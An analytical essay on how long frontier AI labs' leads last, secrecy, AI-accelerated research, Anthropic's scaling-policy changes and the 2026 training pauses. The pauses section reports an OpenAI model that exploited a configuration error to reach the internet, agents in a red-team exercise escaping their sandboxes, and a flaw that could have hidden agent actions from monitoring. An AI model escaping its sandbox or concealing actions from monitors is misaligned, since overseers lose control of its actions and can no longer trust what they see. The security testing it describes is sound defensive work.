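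## How long a lead lasts, and what could lengthen it

Sutskever's expectation that rivals will soon match any advance fits the public record. Since early 2024, no model has led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for much more than three months. But a public ranking depends on when companies release their models, and a company may have had a model, or the method behind it, long before its release.

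### How Epoch AI measures a lead

A single benchmark cannot track the lead for long, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability score, C, and fits a curve to each benchmark:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here d is the capability at which a model should get 50% on the benchmark, and a sets how quickly results improve around that point. If d is 150 and a is 0.1, a model at 150 should get 50% and one at 160 should get 73%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the highest capability score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point equals a little less than a month of frontier progress.

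Epoch AI measures a model's lead as the number of days from its release to the release of the next model with a higher score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took first place, and their median lead was about seven weeks.

### Companies lead for longer than models do

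When a new model takes first place, it often comes from the company that already held it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, first place passed from one company to another only nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, and OpenAI held it for about 80% of that time.

A better guide to a company's lead is how long its rivals took to match the model that put it ahead. The table shows this time for GPT-4 and for the models that later took first place from another company, up to the end of 2025.

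| Model | Company | Release | Days until another company's model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
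| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 126 |

After GPT-4, the median lead is 78 days. OpenAI's leads mostly lasted longer than its rivals', which is some evidence that a lab can keep a private advantage, although more compute could produce the same pattern.

Some of these numbers depend on tiny differences in score. Four of the 17 new records beat the old one by less than a point, and the margin of error on most scores is several points. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring only 0.3 points higher. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro. If that counts as a tie, OpenAI's lead lasted 56 days instead of 126.

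Even the order can change when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the index. GPT-5.5 Pro was just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the July edition but behind it by September. In November, Epoch AI started publishing the probability that one model is better than another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

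### How far behind the followers are

For developers behind the frontier, the useful measure is how old the leading model was when they matched it. Epoch AI calculated this for open-weight models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was no better.

On 28 May, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. No model had scored that high before Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, so open-weight models were a little over six months behind.

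Epoch AI bases its main figure on a more generous rule. It resamples its benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months by this rule, and six months if the open-weight model must score higher outright. Scores differed by 8 points on average, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

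A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows until its next release. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026, which put it only about four and a half months behind the frontier.

These averages may make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

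An average over many benchmarks can also hide when followers acquire a particularly important ability. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what it repairs. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, was months behind the frontier on average, but Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch AI's offline tests it used this method to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and with no human help. The team could not repeat this with Chrome.

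### Why a public ranking can misstate a research lead

Suppose the leader finishes a model and holds it for h₁ months before release, and a rival later finishes an equally good model and holds it for h₂ months. Then:

research lead = public lead + h₁ − h₂

Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. GPT-4's public lead lasted 11 and a half months, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. If Anthropic finished pre-training Opus three months before its release, OpenAI's research lead was more than 15 months. If Anthropic also waited seven months, the research lead was about the same as the public one.

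When public leads are short, how long each lab holds a finished model before releasing it can matter more than anything else. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, raising the record from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to 174. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual pace. But by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the same score, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. OpenAI couldn't have copied Fable 5.2 in ten days, so both companies must have been working on models of this standard for months, and the ranking doesn't show which had one first.

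Price can distort the comparison too. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which do more computation for each answer and cost more. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day in April 2026, with scores of 158.7 and 161.7 in Epoch AI's September data. That difference equals two and a half months of ordinary progress, although the two versions presumably rest on much the same research. A rival that matched GPT-5.5 but sold no Pro version would have seemed that far behind OpenAI.

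Benchmarks also miss some of what makes a model useful, and developers can train for the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index, but in *AI #197* Mowshowitz found Astra clever but worse than its predecessors for many purposes, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is only one user's opinion, but if many users found the same gap between scores and usefulness, that would be a reason to doubt that the labs are as close as their scores suggest.

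Companies also keep some models from the public entirely, at least for a time. In 2026 they did so in several ways:

- Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about a month before publishing test results for it, and at that point had no plans to release it.
- Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and it took first place in a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis before the public could use it. It came only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #192*, thought it looked like a large improvement.
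- Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.
- Anthropic also had a newer model in internal use when it released Mythos 5.2. And an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 was better at AI research than the one it released, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

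The last case matters most here because a lab whose best research model never appears in a ranking could be further ahead than outsiders can see.

### What employees learn early

Shlegeris tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with its private information, and a crystal ball that showed him what he would know a certain number of months later. He decided he would be indifferent if the crystal ball saw about two and a half months ahead. Lab employees he asked gave similar answers, although nobody has done a proper survey.

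His estimate probably understates the commercial advantage, because he was asking how much the information would help him make AI safe, and he thinks most secrets about architecture and algorithms matter little for that. A trick that halved the cost of training might be very valuable to a rival even if it didn't help him at all. He also has friends at the labs and hears a lot of gossip, so he already knows more than most outsiders.

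Some of his examples are of real secrets. He says OpenAI kept o1 private for ten months. He counts from November 2023, when its predecessor Q* is known to have existed, so the ten months run from an early project to a release, whereas GPT-4's seven months began with a finished pre-training run.

Other examples suggest that labs misjudge what is secret. Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute when DeepMind published it, which would mean that at least three labs had the same secret. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about its method for reasoning models while it was hiding that work. A lab that cannot tell whether its rivals have an idea will struggle to decide how much to spend protecting it.

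Shlegeris also doubts that secret methods give leading labs much of an advantage, since open-weight models do fairly well with less compute and worse data. But he says the developers of those models probably relied a good deal on distillation. If they did, their methods may lag further behind than their scores do.

He thinks intense competition now leads companies to release models soon after finishing them, and that OpenAI probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He expects this to reverse if one lab gets far enough ahead, because that lab could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one.

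### How AI researchers could make a lead grow

A lab would have a strong reason to do that if its model were good at AI research. The model would help build a better one, which would help even more with the next. Rivals with weaker models would get less help, so the leader would pull further ahead.

If the leader's research goes 1.25 times as fast as its rivals', in a year it makes progress that would take them 15 months, so its lead grows by three months.

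This assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader. Let L be the lead in months, s the leader's speed compared with what rivals manage by their own efforts, and c the share of the lead that rivals recover each month from the leader's papers, products and former employees. Then, each month:

change in L = (s − 1) − cL

The lead stops growing when it reaches (s − 1)/c, because at that point rivals recover as much each month as the leader gains. The table shows how a lead would grow from zero, using made-up values for s and c.

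| Leader's speed | Share of lead recovered each month | Lead after one year | Lead after three years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% | 1.7 months | 2.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 1.25 | 5% | 2.3 months | 4.2 months | 5 months |
| 1.25 | None | 3 months | 9 months | None |
| 2 | 10% | 7 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 5% | 9 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 2 | None | 12 months | 36 months | None |

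Secrecy makes only a modest difference in the first year, when there is little for rivals to copy, but a large difference after three years. By then, with a speed of 1.25, perfect secrecy would give the leader almost four times the lead it would have if rivals recovered 10% of the lead each month.

A lab that needs customers can't realistically keep its models completely secret, because rivals can buy access too. Holding models back also means losing revenue that could have paid for chips. The leader's best compromise might be to sell a product that reveals little about the underlying model, and Shlegeris thinks labs already have a commercial reason to move in this direction.

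So far the leader's speed has been fixed, but the argument about AI researchers says that it should rise with the lead. Suppose each month of lead makes the leader's research faster by a further k. The monthly change in the lead becomes:

change in L = (k − c)L

The lead grows only if k is larger than c. Take a lab with a three-month lead and a k of 5%, so that its research is 15% faster than its rivals'. If rivals recover 2% of the lead each month (c), the lead grows to 4.3 months after a year and keeps growing at an increasing rate. If they recover 10%, it shrinks to 1.6 months. People who disagree about whether AI research will let one lab keep extending its lead are largely disagreeing about k and c, and there are no good public measurements of either.

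A lab's lead depends on its speed relative to its rivals. If AI doubles the pace of research at every frontier lab, nobody pulls ahead, and a four-month lead shrinks to two months because rivals can cover the same ground in half the time. Those two months might matter more than they used to, though, since the leader can do more with them.

### Evidence that research is speeding up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, had unusually good access to the company's internal information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI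 stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

Some specialists had expected a much smaller effect. Mowshowitz notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Public scores in Epoch AI's September data allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. But the highest score from any company rose only about 1.2 times as fast after early October 2025 as before. Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 in September 2025 and had caught up by June 2026. Some of its extra speed may therefore have been the usual advantage of a follower,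 which can learn from the leader.

These scores leave out some of the evidence METR had, including unreleased models. Mowshowitz says the acceleration is clear only when those models are counted. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then went back to its old pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

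Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it knows things its rivals would like to know. But it loses little by being cautious, so the redactions aren't strong evidence that it has a large lead.

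People also disagree about how large the acceleration is. A few days after METR's report, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the report, that Anthropic had already crossed it, and Mowshowitz found the company's position impossible to reconcile with METR's numbers. The disagreement may be partly because METR's estimate was for the newer internal model, though Mowshowitz says the two models are fairly close in ability.

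Fable 5.2's score slightly strengthens the case that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's trend predicted a record of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range that reached 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this score is a single data point.

None of this shows that Anthropic's lead is growing. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same unusually high score within ten days, so whatever is making Anthropic faster may be making OpenAI faster too. The public evidence fits a shared acceleration among the leading labs better than it fits one lab pulling ahead. However, that evidence would look the same if either lab were keeping a much better model for its own research.

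### Whether smaller developers can keep up

If the frontier labs all speed up together, they could still leave everyone else behind. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT consider a developer that spends the same amount on training every year, while a frontier lab multiplies its spending. Both benefit from cheaper chips and from methods that the whole field shares. If they start with effective compute C₀, then after t years the small developer has aᵗC₀ and the frontier lab has bᵗC₀, where b is larger than a and both are larger than 1. With P(C) as the performance that a given amount of effective compute buys, the gap between them is:

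P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

Although the gap in compute grows forever, the gap in performance can shrink or level off. If P has an upper limit, as a test score does, both developers eventually get close to it and the gap shrinks toward zero. If P has no upper limit and grows fairly regularly, the gap closes only if P rises more slowly than log(log C), which is very slow. At exactly that rate, the gap settles at a constant, because the logarithms of the two compute figures stay in roughly the same ratio, and taking the logarithm again turns a fixed ratio into a fixed difference.

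The same ability can fall on either side of this line, depending on how one measures it. Suppose a long task consists of many steps, and a model has a chance ε of getting each step wrong. The number of steps it can complete with a probability q of making no mistakes is:

n = log q / log(1 − ε)

Suppose a frontier lab and a small developer both start with a 10% error rate. The lab halves its rate every year, and the small developer every two years.

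| Year | Error rate, frontier lab | Error rate, small developer | Gap in success rate per step | Steps at 50% success, frontier lab | Steps at 50% success, small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5 points | 27 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.9 points | 111 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.1 points | 443 | 55 |

Customers who want single steps done correctly will care less and less which model they buy, while those with a 400-step project will find that only the frontier lab's model has a good chance of finishing it. Fogelson and colleagues give chess as a case where followers have caught up for most people's purposes. The strongest engines may keep improving for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

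When leading labs keep their progress private, others catch up more slowly. As long as the field still shares some improvements, a stays above 1, and gaps on measures with an upper limit eventually close, though this can take a very long time. By the paper's estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. If shared methods and cheaper chips give a small developer ten times as much effective compute each year, it can halve its error rate in about two years. If the leading labs' secrecy cuts that growth to three times a year, halving the error rate takes about four years, and at 1.5 times a year it takes 11.

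Some rewards go entirely to whoever is best, however small the difference. A government contract may go to the model with the highest score even if the runner-up is nearly as good. In such cases the catch-up result is no help, because a follower can get closer every year and still lose.

AI research itself may be one of the abilities on which gaps persist, if what matters is how long a project a model can complete without help. That would also make it easier for a lab to use its lead to extend it. Mowshowitz describes a different measure of progress that OpenAI recently published, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is a version of the loss, so it too has a floor. If other labs publish theirs, the figures will probably converge, even if the gap is growing in the length of research project that the labs' models can finish.

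## What difference one organisation makes

The counterfactual delay is how much later rivals would have reached a result if the lab that got there first had never existed. The lab's lead time, which is how long rivals actually took to match it, may be shorter than this because they could follow the lab. Nobody can observe the counterfactual delay directly, but a simple model of a race shows what it depends on.

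### A race between five labs

Imagine five labs looking for the same idea. Each finds it at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, so any one of them working alone would need two years on average. If they search independently, their rates add up to a combined rate R, and the average wait for the first success is 1/R. Here R is 2.5 and the wait is 0.4 years. Without one lab, whose rate is r, the wait becomes 1/(R − r), or 0.5 years. Losing the lab therefore causes an average delay of:

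1/(R − r) − 1/R = (r/R) × 1/(R − r)

That comes to 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The right-hand side shows why. The lab had a one-in-five chance (r/R) of being first. Four times out of five, someone else would have won anyway, so the lab's absence causes no delay. If the lab would have been first, the others need another six months on average from the day it would have succeeded. Their earlier work doesn't shorten this, because at a constant rate a team that has searched for a year is no closer than one that starts today.

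If only this lab favours an idea, the lab's rate is still 0.5, but the other four have a combined rate of only 0.1, so without the lab the field waits ten years.

| | Five equal labs | An idea the others neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait with the lab | 0.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Average wait without it | 0.5 years | 10 years |
| Average delay from losing it | 0.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Delay if it would have been first | 0.5 years | 10 years |

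The lab is equally good at research in both columns. It makes about 80 times as much difference in the second column only because nobody else was pursuing the same idea.

### When the assumptions fail

In the model, labs search independently, but real labs read the same papers and tend to make the same bets. Suppose the other four labs, with equal probability, either all take an idea seriously, with a combined rate of 3.9 a year, or all dismiss it, with a combined rate of 0.1. Their average rate is still 2, as before, but the average wait without the fifth lab is now about five years instead of six months. If the fifth lab finds the idea first, the probability that the others had dismissed it rises from 50% to 88%. Correlation can also make a lab matter less. If all five labs are waiting for the same chips, they may finish within days of each other.

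The rates probably aren't constant either. If the others' rate on the neglected idea starts at 0.1 per year and doubles annually, as it might while chips get cheaper, the average wait falls from ten years to two and a half. If the rate instead halves annually because the field has moved on, there is an 87% chance that nobody ever finds the idea.

The model also leaves out copying. If rivals can copy any success within three months, a lab that wins the five-way race leads by at most three months. A lab that finds the neglected idea also leads by three months, even though the field would otherwise have taken ten years to find it. A short lead is therefore not evidence that a lab was replaceable. Merton argued that copying also hides what rivals would have found by themselves. Clancy cites a study of the American patent office's move to disclose applications after 18 months. The number of later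 applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15%, presumably because some inventors had read about the idea and dropped it.

Finally, removing a lab from the model also removes its people and chips, which in reality would go somewhere else. If the other four labs hired all its staff and used its chips equally well, R would still be 2.5 and there would be no delay. This matters a good deal for Anthropic, because several of its founders had worked on scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Without Anthropic, many of them might have stayed.

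### Three views of one lab's importance

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that clever new techniques don't matter very much to AI progress. According to his "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he first wrote down in 2017, only about seven things do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two factors that keep the calculations numerically stable. If he is right, most labs are replaceable, because any company with enough chips, data and competent engineers would reach roughly the same place. Sebastian Raschka reaches a similar conclusion from the way researchers move between companies.

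Amodei's hypothesis weakens any claim that Anthropic is needed for AI to advance, but he doesn't conclude that his company makes no difference. The hypothesis is about what models can do, and a company also decides how to test them, when to release them and what to tell governments.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that a lab makes a difference through its work at the frontier. It said that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody needs to produce convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expected to require large models. The company added that an organisation needs the know-how to put new safety methods into real products quickly, as well as the research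 itself. It accepted that this work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and described its position as a balancing act.

Its critics think the balance is wrong. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online post sharing the document, found the reasoning coherent but said the main disagreements were about how likely Anthropic was to accelerate a race, and how bad that would be. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accused both companies of rushing into self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. An early sign of the incentive they worry about was a pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch in 2023, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

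If such pressure makes the other four labs in the model search 10% faster when a fifth enters, their combined rate rises from 2 to 2.2, and the newcomer adds 0.5. The first success then comes after 0.37 years instead of 0.5, so the newcomer has brought the idea forward by almost seven weeks, rather than the five it would have been without the pressure. Earlier discovery is a gain if the idea is a safety method, but it leaves everyone else less time to prepare if the idea is a dangerous capability.

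Anthropic can reply that it did hold back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research until after ChatGPT's release. This may have delayed the public arrival of chatbots by six to eight months, but that assumes Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT, which nobody knows. Holding Claude back stopped mattering once a rival released a chatbot. The episode partly supports each view. Anthropic was replaceable as the company that would bring chatbots to the public, but its choice may have affected the date, and it joined the competition once there was one.

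Anthropic also says that it builds frontier models because its participation matters, yet it won't promise to stop because, it says, others would carry on regardless. Both claims can be true only if its influence comes mainly through something other than the pace of progress, such as safety research or the standards that other companies adopt.

### Anthropic changes its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which linked dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote at the time that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

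Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), whether Anthropic must delay depends on its competitors. The rules apply once it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If some competitors do have or will soon have such a model, and there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If one competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that would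 also be practical for Anthropic, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The race model shows the logic of the new policy, which commits Anthropic to stop only where stopping would have the most effect. In the model, a lab that stops changes a lot if nobody else is near, but little if four equal rivals are close behind.

But this situation may never occur. The policy does not define a "significant lead" in months, and public leads since early 2024 have mostly lasted less than three months. So even if Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research, as some people think, it could reasonably say that it lacks the lead that would oblige it to wait. The other condition is no easier to meet, since it requires strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor. Anthropic kept these commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*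 (2026), which took effect in July.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Probably no single company could achieve the strongest security Anthropic had imagined for future models, and the research organisation RAND has judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

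Holden Karnofsky gave a more candid account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He led the rewrite, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. He also says the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Everyone knew that declaring a model over the policy's threshold could force a ruinous pause with little public benefit, so there was enormous pressure to find that it wasn't. He felt that pressure himself, but doesn't believe it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

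This is the best argument for the change, but it also counts against it. If commercial pressure can distort a decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can presumably also distort one about whether a lead is significant.

Readers who replied to the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were often angry. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another thought people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. He pointed out that he and METR had suggested escape clauses in 2023 for cases where rivals rushed ahead, and that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken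 its commitments.

This dispute is partly about what Anthropic promised, but the more relevant question here is whether one lab can change what others do. Karnofsky mostly treats political will as a fact that Anthropic has to work around. A critic in the same discussion replied that political will depends partly on what leading labs tell the public, and that Anthropic should say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. In the model's terms, Karnofsky takes the other labs' rates as given, while the critic thinks a leading lab can lower them. Some evidence on this question was available seven months later.

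### The pauses of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace of development. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed, and Elon Musk voiced support. President Trump was sceptical.

OpenAI stopped first, for a more pressing reason. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes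 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

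Anthropic's pause was less urgent and longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model until at least January, six weeks or more, to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said no incident had caused the delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. It also reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

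In October he had also claimed credit for an earlier delay, writing that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of its several-month lead. The table shows all three cases, with some of what rivals released or announced in the meantime.

| Period | What stopped | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2026 | General release of Anthropic's Mythos | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April |
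| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pre-training of Anthropic's next base model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November |

Rivals kept releasing models after OpenAI's pause began, as Karnofsky would have predicted, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Opus 5.5 came out only two days into the pause, so Anthropic must have finished most of the work on it long before. A real response, such as moving chips to a bigger training run, would take months to produce anything outsiders could see.

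The pauses were also too short to show up in the public rankings. At its usual pace, Epoch AI's index rises 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 in six weeks, both less than the margin of error on most scores. Investors may not see any effect from the Anthropic delay until the second half of 2027, and then only if the delay runs past January, according to a Yahoo Finance estimate reported in UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the fuller Chinese edition of the same article.

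Anthropic's delay is especially hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It adds that the products that bring in money arrived on schedule.

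So the episode refutes the extreme claim that no frontier lab would ever stop training for safety's sake while its competitors carried on, because OpenAI briefly did. But it can't show that a lab would accept a large loss. In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. His prediction has held so far, since OpenAI stopped after a breach of its own security and Anthropic stopped by choice for a few weeks.

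### Why the labs want everyone to slow down together

The race model suggests that one company's pause achieves little. If one of five equal labs stops for six weeks at the start of the race, the first success comes about a week later on average, compared with six weeks later if all five stop. But for an idea that the other labs neglect, a six-week pause by the one interested lab delays the result by about five weeks. A lab that wants to slow the field therefore needs either a large lead or its rivals' agreement.

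Labs would find it hard to agree to slow down without a government, because competitors who do so may look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. In his second essay, Amodei instead proposed a law requiring a company that trains a significantly stronger model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, with some exceptions for safety work. The delay is meant to limit how much a lab could use a lead in AI research to extend that lead. In the meantime, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days.

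OpenAI replied within hours with a proposal, but didn't announce a delay of its own. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies could raise that limit as their safety methods improve. They didn't say what part the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The labs' motives are open to question. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slower race would suit the labs financially, since each new model costs more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry should slow down, but he has a financial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips the labs use. People also disagree about whether good management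 would be enough to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, it matters much less which company is in front.

Anthropic published an essay, and its largest competitor endorsed the general idea the same day. This response shows that one lab has some influence over what other labs say. Whether that influence extends to what they do will depend on whether they accept a rule that requires them to give something up.

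### How the safety framework spread

The written safety framework has a longer record, and it best supports the view that a lab makes a difference by setting standards.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic announces plans for public commitments tied to what its models can do |
| 2023 | Karnofsky and METR develop the responsible scaling policy and pitch it to companies |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
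| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish their own |
| 2025 | California, New York and the European Union adopt rules under which large developers must write such frameworks |

Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies, and that the principles behind these policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, also treats the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

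The mechanism is plausible. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and that they find it much easier to require what companies already do. Once three leading labs had published frameworks, a legislator could ask for one without anyone calling it impossible.

Still, there are strong reasons to think something similar would have come without Anthropic. The design came partly from METR, which could have taken it to another lab first. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues from several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training and release. The British government was asking AI companies for their safety policies before its summit that November. OpenAI announced its preparedness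 team in October, five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out, and companies usually need longer than that to plan such a team. By the standards of this history, the framework looks like a multiple, though the people who developed it had a good deal of contact with each other.

If Anthropic hadn't existed, the first framework might have come a few months later, probably from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That is a guess, and the delay could have been longer if no company had wanted to go first with a document that might embarrass it later. The contents might also have differed. Other companies could compare their own frameworks with the first one, so a weaker first framework could have set a lower standard.

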